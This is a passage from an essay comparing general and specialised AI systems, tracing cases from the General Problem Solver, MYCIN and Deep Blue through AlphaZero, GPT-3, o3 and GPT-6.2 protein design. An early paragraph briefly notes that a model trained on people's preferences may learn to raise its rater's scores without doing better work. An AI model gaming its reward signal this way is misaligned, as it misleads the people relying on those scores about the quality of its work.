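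The psychologist Adam Mastroianni thinks the obstacle is permanent. In Experimental History's *Infinite midwit*, he distinguishes objective intelligence, which solves problems with clear boundaries and verifiable answers, from subjective intelligence, which deals with questions such as how to live a good life. He says the two are unrelated. Intelligence tests measure only the first, so he isn't surprised that their scores correlate. Writing needs both, and he finds that language models have perfect grammar but produce nothing he wants to read. He argues that scaling can't fix this, because developers can't reduce an error they can't measure.

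But developers can measure what people prefer without being able to define it, as Yin and colleagues did when they trained a model on open-ended conversation. As with the faked bathroom, a model trained this way may learn to get higher scores from the network that rates it without doing better work. This makes training on matters of taste unreliable, but still possible. The 2025 agents' few successes on the Remote Labor Index included logos, advertisements and sound effects, which are also matters of taste.

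Other writers Mastroianni cites share his dislike of AI prose, but a blind comparison would be better evidence. Even if he is right about prose, work that draws on few domains can also be hard to verify. For example, it is hard to verify that a four-line poem is good.

### Measuring what remains

Researchers could isolate integration by giving agents two versions of the same project. In the bathroom project, the client supplied a scanned plan, site photographs and measurements, and wanted a floor plan and furniture layouts as well as the pictures. One version would give the agent only the client's brief. For the other, an architect would first divide the job into parts and list the facts that matter to each, such as a pipe in one photograph that limits where the bath can go. Both versions would use the same software and allow the same number of human reviews, so weak drawing skills and poor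 checking should affect them about equally. If agents did much better with the architect's list, that would suggest that deciding what was relevant was a large part of the difficulty.

The scores on the parts would provide another check. Suppose a project has three parts that must all be right, and the agent gets them right 90, 80 and 90 percent of the time. If its failures are independent, it should complete about 65 percent of whole projects. If they tend to occur in the same projects, it could complete up to 80 percent, and if they never coincide, it should complete 60 percent. An agent that completed only 40 percent would be at least 20 points below any rate consistent with its scores on the separate parts.

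GDPval's detailed instructions are a little like the architect's list, and the freelance briefs a little like the client's. But the two tests use different projects and kinds of product, so GPT-5's fall from 38.8 percent on GDPval to 1.7 percent on the freelance projects can't take the place of this experiment.

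## What the history of narrow and general systems shows

Until someone runs such an experiment, the order in which machines have mastered different kinds of work offers another test. If integrative reasoning is harder to automate than specialised skill, programs for single tasks should have come first, and each success should have brought engineers little closer to a program that can draw on many fields. If the scaling view is right, methods with less built-in knowledge should have caught up as computation grew, and general systems should eventually have started to beat specialised ones in their own fields.

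Both predictions could come true. A general model that classifies financial news better than a specialised model has still only done a specialised task.

### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon tried to build a general program before most of the famous specialised ones existed. They started work on the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957 and described it in 1959. It used a method called means-ends analysis:

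1. Compare the present situation with the goal and pick out a difference.
2. Look up an operation that reduces that kind of difference.
3. If something prevents the operation, make removing the obstacle a new goal and return to step 1.

Newell and Simon illustrated this with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between the current situation and the goal is distance, which a car can reduce. The car won't start without a new battery, so getting one becomes the new goal.

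The method was general, but a person had to provide the objects, the operations, the possible differences and a table showing which operations reduced which differences. For the school run, someone would have had to think of batteries and repair shops beforehand. Dreyfus thought no programmer could finish this work of deciding what is relevant. A decade after the project began, Ernst and Newell (1967) were still dealing with how to describe problems to such a program in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*. By 1969 GPS had solved problems of eleven kinds, including the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and simple integrals.

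GPS also handled large searches poorly, because the number of possible sequences of operations grew exponentially with their length. The table of differences helped only where someone had found a good way to divide up the problem. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill blamed this exponential growth, or "combinatorial explosion", for much of the field's disappointing progress. The British government then stopped funding AI research at most universities.

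The General Problem Solver (GPS) makes the early record better evidence that general intelligence is harder to automate than specialised skill, because it shows that researchers tried to build a general program and failed. But GPS learned nothing from data and ran on computers with tiny memories, so supporters of scaling would also have expected it to fail.

### What the builders fixed in advance

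Many researchers turned to writing down what experts in one field knew. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred if-then rules to recommend antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. When two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties a and b, it combined them as

a + b(1 − a)

so certainties of 0.6 and 0.5 became 0.8. In a study published in 1979, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients without knowing who had recommended them. They rated 65 percent of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for five members of Stanford's own infectious disease faculty.

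MYCIN's builders chose the diseases, the questions and the drugs. In 1984 John McCarthy pointed out that MYCIN, given a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The patient would die of fluid loss long before the treatment ended. Rules like MYCIN's also left out expertise that doctors couldn't put into words, as Transformer notes.

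Deep Blue's builders specified even more in advance. The machine that beat Kasparov in 1997 examined about 200 million chess positions a second and judged them by some 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king. Engineers chose those features and set many of their weights by hand, and grandmasters helped prepare its opening moves.

IBM's Watson beat two champions at the television quiz Jeopardy! in 2011. It looked much broader because the clues could be about almost anything, but every clue had the same form and a short answer. Watson searched a large store of documents for possible answers, scored each one with many separate programs, and combined the scores using weights learned from old clues. In the category "U.S. Cities" it answered "Toronto", partly because it had learned to give little weight to category titles, which its builders had found were often a poor guide. A cancer centre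 in Texas later tried to adapt Watson to recommend treatments. By the time it put the project on hold, the centre had spent about $62 million and had never used the system to treat patients.

In Mind Matters' *Wide AI, While Still Just Automation, Is a Genuine Advance*, Erik Larson argues that all such systems are narrow because engineers first translate a problem into a form that a computer can use, then specify the steps that will solve it, and both choices exclude everything else. This account describes MYCIN, Deep Blue and Watson well. Larson thinks it also applies to language models, whose breadth he attributes to the scale of their training data.

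### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's game-playing programs became more general as researchers built less knowledge into them. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used one network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. A search then explored the suggested moves. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself.

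| System | Learned from human games | Rules available during search | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Yes | Yes | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | Yes | Go |
| AlphaZero (2017) | No | Yes | Go, chess and shogi |
| MuZero (2019) | No | No | Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games |

AlphaGo Zero also didn't use the features of Go positions that engineers had designed for AlphaGo. It beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. AlphaZero no longer exploited the fact that a rotated Go position is equivalent to the original, because this isn't true in chess. In 1,000 games against the chess engine Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

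MuZero learned its own substitute for the rules. It has three functions:

s = h(observations)

(r, s′) = g(s, a)

(p, v) = f(s)

The function h turns what MuZero has observed into an internal state s. Given a possible action a, g predicts the immediate reward r and the next state s′. The function f outputs probabilities p for the next action and an estimate v of the eventual result. MuZero can therefore plan by applying g repeatedly, without reconstructing the board or the screen. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games and beat the best previous average result on the Atari games.

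These results fit the bitter lesson, since each program did at least as well as its predecessor with less human knowledge. But although the method had become general, each trained system remained narrow. DeepMind trained a separate network for every game, so the one that played chess couldn't play Go. The method also still needed a clear score and a way to practise a huge number of times. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself, on thousands of specialised chips, but a system learning to run a company couldn't practise on that many real companies.

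### GPT-3 and the move to a single trained system

Unlike MuZero, GPT-3 handled many tasks with one set of weights, but it was usually worse than the best specialised systems. In 2020 OpenAI tested it on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, with 32 examples of each task in its input. It scored 71.8, compared with 69.0 for BERT-Large after further training for those tasks and 89.0 for the best system trained that way.

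GPT-3 also weakens Larson's argument. Text is a fixed representation, but people can use it to describe almost any intellectual task, and GPT-3's builders didn't have to know which tasks people would describe. The GPS team had also wanted a representation that would suit many problems, but a programmer had to translate each problem into it, whereas anyone can give GPT-3 a new task by writing a sentence. Larson is right that this doesn't prove human-level generality. However, he took the launch of GPT-5 in 2025 as a sign that scaling had run out, and the large gains since then count against that.

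### Financial text

In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the data company Bloomberg introduced a language model specialised for finance. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) described it in *BloombergGPT*. The model had 50 billion weights and was trained on a nearly even mixture of financial and general text. They argued from earlier results that general models couldn't replace specialised ones.

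Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared ChatGPT and GPT-4 with smaller models, each trained for one task. The last column below gives the smaller model's score on each task.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Task-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of news and posts | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
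| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Answering a series of questions about financial reports | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

GPT-4's lead was largest on the questions, which require several steps of calculation. The small models were clearly better at classifying headlines and finding names, but their performance could depend heavily on their training data. A model trained on similar financial documents scored 82.7 at finding names, while the same kind of model trained on a general collection scored only 17.2.

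Specialised data did help BloombergGPT. It beat a general model with 66 billion weights by 75.1 to 51.6 on the sentiment task and by 43.4 to 27.9 on the questions. GPT-4 seems to have more than made up for that advantage through greater size or better training. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's size, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

### Programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) makes a closer comparison, between OpenAI's own models. OpenAI trained o1, a general reasoning model, further on programming to make o1-ioi. Engineers also designed a procedure for choosing among its answers. For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs and a set of test inputs. The procedure grouped programs that gave the same outputs, ranked the groups and submitted the most promising programs. The later model o3 didn't use this procedure.

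| System | Rating on the contest site Codeforces |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that failed the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, full procedure | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Under the standard formula for such ratings, a competitor with a lead of d points should beat the other with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

o3's rating is 510 points higher than that of the full o1-ioi system, which implies that o3 would beat it about 95 percent of the time. On the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics problems, o1-ioi scored 213 points with the 50 submissions per problem that human contestants are allowed, and o3 scored 395.64. The threshold for a gold medal was about 360.

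During training, o3 developed its own version of part of the engineers' procedure. When an answer was hard to check, it often wrote a second, slow but simple program and compared the outputs of the two. This is good evidence that training can replace some hand-built strategies. But o3 was also trained with far more computation than o1, and reinforcement learning on coding probably contributed to its success, so it was a generalist with a lot of relevant practice.

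Hand-built procedures can still help a weaker model. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, generated many answers with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, grouped them by behaviour and ranked them. Their system was the first using an open-weight model to reach the gold medal standard at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), in 2025.

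### The Mathematical Olympiad

Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program that made geometric deductions by rule. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and searched for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof practised on millions of problems. Together the systems scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

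A year later a version of Gemini, Google's general model, scored 35 points within the students' time limit. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. But Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, say Google had trained this version further on mathematical reasoning, given it a collection of good solutions and added hints about Olympiad problems to its instructions. The two contests had different problems, so the seven-point difference isn't an exact measure of progress.

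AlphaProof wasn't purely specialised either, since it began with a pre-trained language model. Its builders had fixed the form of the problem and the method of search, while Gemini's builders had added expertise through training and instructions. Expertise added this way was easier to combine with other abilities. Two months later, an advanced version of the same Gemini model reached gold medal standard in the finals of a university programming contest and solved a problem that no student team could (Breuer, 2025).

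### Designing proteins with specialised help

The comparison is more mixed in biology, where a model can lead on one task and fail on a closely related one. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), GPT-6.2 wrote code to design the shapes of small proteins that should attach to five medical targets. Specialised models then helped choose the amino acids that would produce each shape and pick candidates for the laboratory.

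Of the 322 proteins tested, 35 attached to their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). Eighteen of the 35 attached to one target and only one attached to another. An earlier study of the specialised model RFdiffusion reported higher success rates, but these rates depend on how strictly researchers filter designs before testing them and on what they count as attachment.

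The results of computer tests varied widely by task. The first row below comes from Infobae and the others from IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*.

| Test | OpenAI's general model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a required fragment | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Predicting how a small molecule fits a protein | About 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predicting a whole protein's shape from its sequence | 0.38 | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

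The last row uses the TM-score. A program lines up the predicted and real shapes, measures the distance dᵢ between each pair of matching amino acids, and calculates

(1/L) Σ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²)

where L is the number of amino acids and d₀ is a distance that depends on L. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a score below 0.5 usually means that the overall fold is wrong. So the general model was better than a specialised one at building a protein around a fragment, but typically couldn't work out the shape of a protein from its sequence.

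Other general models have done well with sequences alone. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* describes a test in which Claude models predicted the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins better than specialised protein models did. Some scientists suspect that such results partly reproduce training data. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets* reports that Martin Pačesa, a structural biologist, expects specialised models to remain better at most individual tasks.

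### Where specialised systems still lead

Weather forecasting is another field where a specialised system leads. Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned from reconstructions of past weather and records of thousands of storms. AFP reported in November 2026 that the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and that the US National Hurricane Center ranked it among its best tools.

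Chess engines have also kept a large lead over language models. In August 2025, OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament for language models, and the former world champion Magnus Carlsen guessed its rating was about 1,200, the level of a modest club player. Stockfish, a chess engine, is rated above 3,500. Newer language models may play much better, but they don't examine millions of positions a second as Stockfish does. Waymo's cars are a similar case in driving.

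All of these systems answer a fixed kind of question with a clear measure of success, but their data probably explains more of their lead. Olympiad problems also have clear standards, and general models have done very well on them, so clear standards can't fully explain the difference. Weather records, protein structures and chess positions are mostly numbers or coordinates, and describing them in ordinary text loses most of the detail. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein model, learned from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had measured in laboratories. It also compared related proteins from many species, because amino acids that change together over evolution often touch in the folded protein.

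General models might catch up if developers trained them on the same data, but developers often have little reason to do so. A language model that can run programs can use Stockfish, just as a person can. This resembles Drexler's collection of specialised services, with a general model selecting which one to use. MYCIN's builders had to decide in advance what would matter for every patient, whereas a general model can determine some of this when it receives a request. In the protein experiments, however, OpenAI's researchers used specialised software to help choose which designs to make, so the result doesn't show that GPT-6.2 could have done the whole project alone.

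### How much the comparisons prove

These are a few well-known cases, and companies are more likely to publicise a general model's wins than its losses. The general systems also usually came later and used more computation. Comparing a new general model with an older specialised one can't separate the benefit of breadth from that of a year's progress.

Specialised models do better when they are compared with general models closer to them in time or design. Extra training and the hand-built procedure raised o1's rating by 541 points, and BloombergGPT beat a general model of roughly similar size on most of the financial tasks above. In both cases, a more capable general model then outperformed the specialised one. This suggests that specialising a model helps at any given time, but that the advantage may disappear when the next general model is released, at least for work with text and code.

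General models also receive specialised training, which makes it harder to credit these victories to breadth. To find out how much breadth contributed, a developer could train two copies of a model using the same amount of computation, one on programming alone and the other on programming and many other subjects. If the second copy programmed better despite less training on it, the other subjects must have helped.

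The historical order still gives the difficulty claim some support. Machines beat the best people at chess in 1997 and at a quiz in 2011, years before any program could give sensible advice on an unexpected combination of problems. But engineers chose chess and quizzes partly because they looked achievable, so these successes aren't a fair sample of specialised work. The order also doesn't show why integrative reasoning came later. It may be inherently harder, or it may have required a method that could learn from a vast range of text. Once that method existed, many abilities improved together, as the scaling view predicts.

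### Which brain-inspired ideas survived

The oldest surviving idea is the neural network. According to Transformer, the *New York Times* called Rosenblatt's perceptron the embryo of a computer that would walk, talk and be conscious. By 1971, hand-written rules dominated the field. Neural networks returned with many layers, faster chips, far more data and a better training method. Brain research contributed little to these improvements, so a basic resemblance to the brain was not enough by itself to make the networks succeed.

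Some more specific ideas from neuroscience also proved useful. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima based a vision network on findings about the visual cortex. Its descendants, convolutional networks, analysed the board for AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program stored past experiences and trained on them again, which its designers compared to replay in the hippocampus. Ideas have also passed from AI to neuroscience, as with Sutton and Barto's rule for learning from reward.

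Engineers left out much of the rest of the brain's design. The leading systems don't use spikes, and standard language models don't change their weights as they work. Language modelling also moved away from feedback. An LSTM feeds its internal state after each word back into the network to help process the next, whereas a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once. That made transformers easier to train on a large scale, and they became far more general than any LSTM had been.

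GPS was modelled on how people solve problems, but it had nothing like neurons. Newell and Simon compared its steps with what students said while solving logic problems aloud. AlphaZero used a neural network loosely descended from ideas about the brain, but its search examined tens of thousands of chess positions a second, far more than any person could.

The record therefore supports a very weak version of the necessity claim, that general intelligence needs some kind of learning network. Even this is uncertain, because all the successful general systems so far belong to one family and researchers have put much less computation into the alternatives. The move to transformers doesn't support the stricter version, which requires feedback within the network and lasting changes to its weights, but that version could still be true of the abilities that present models lack.
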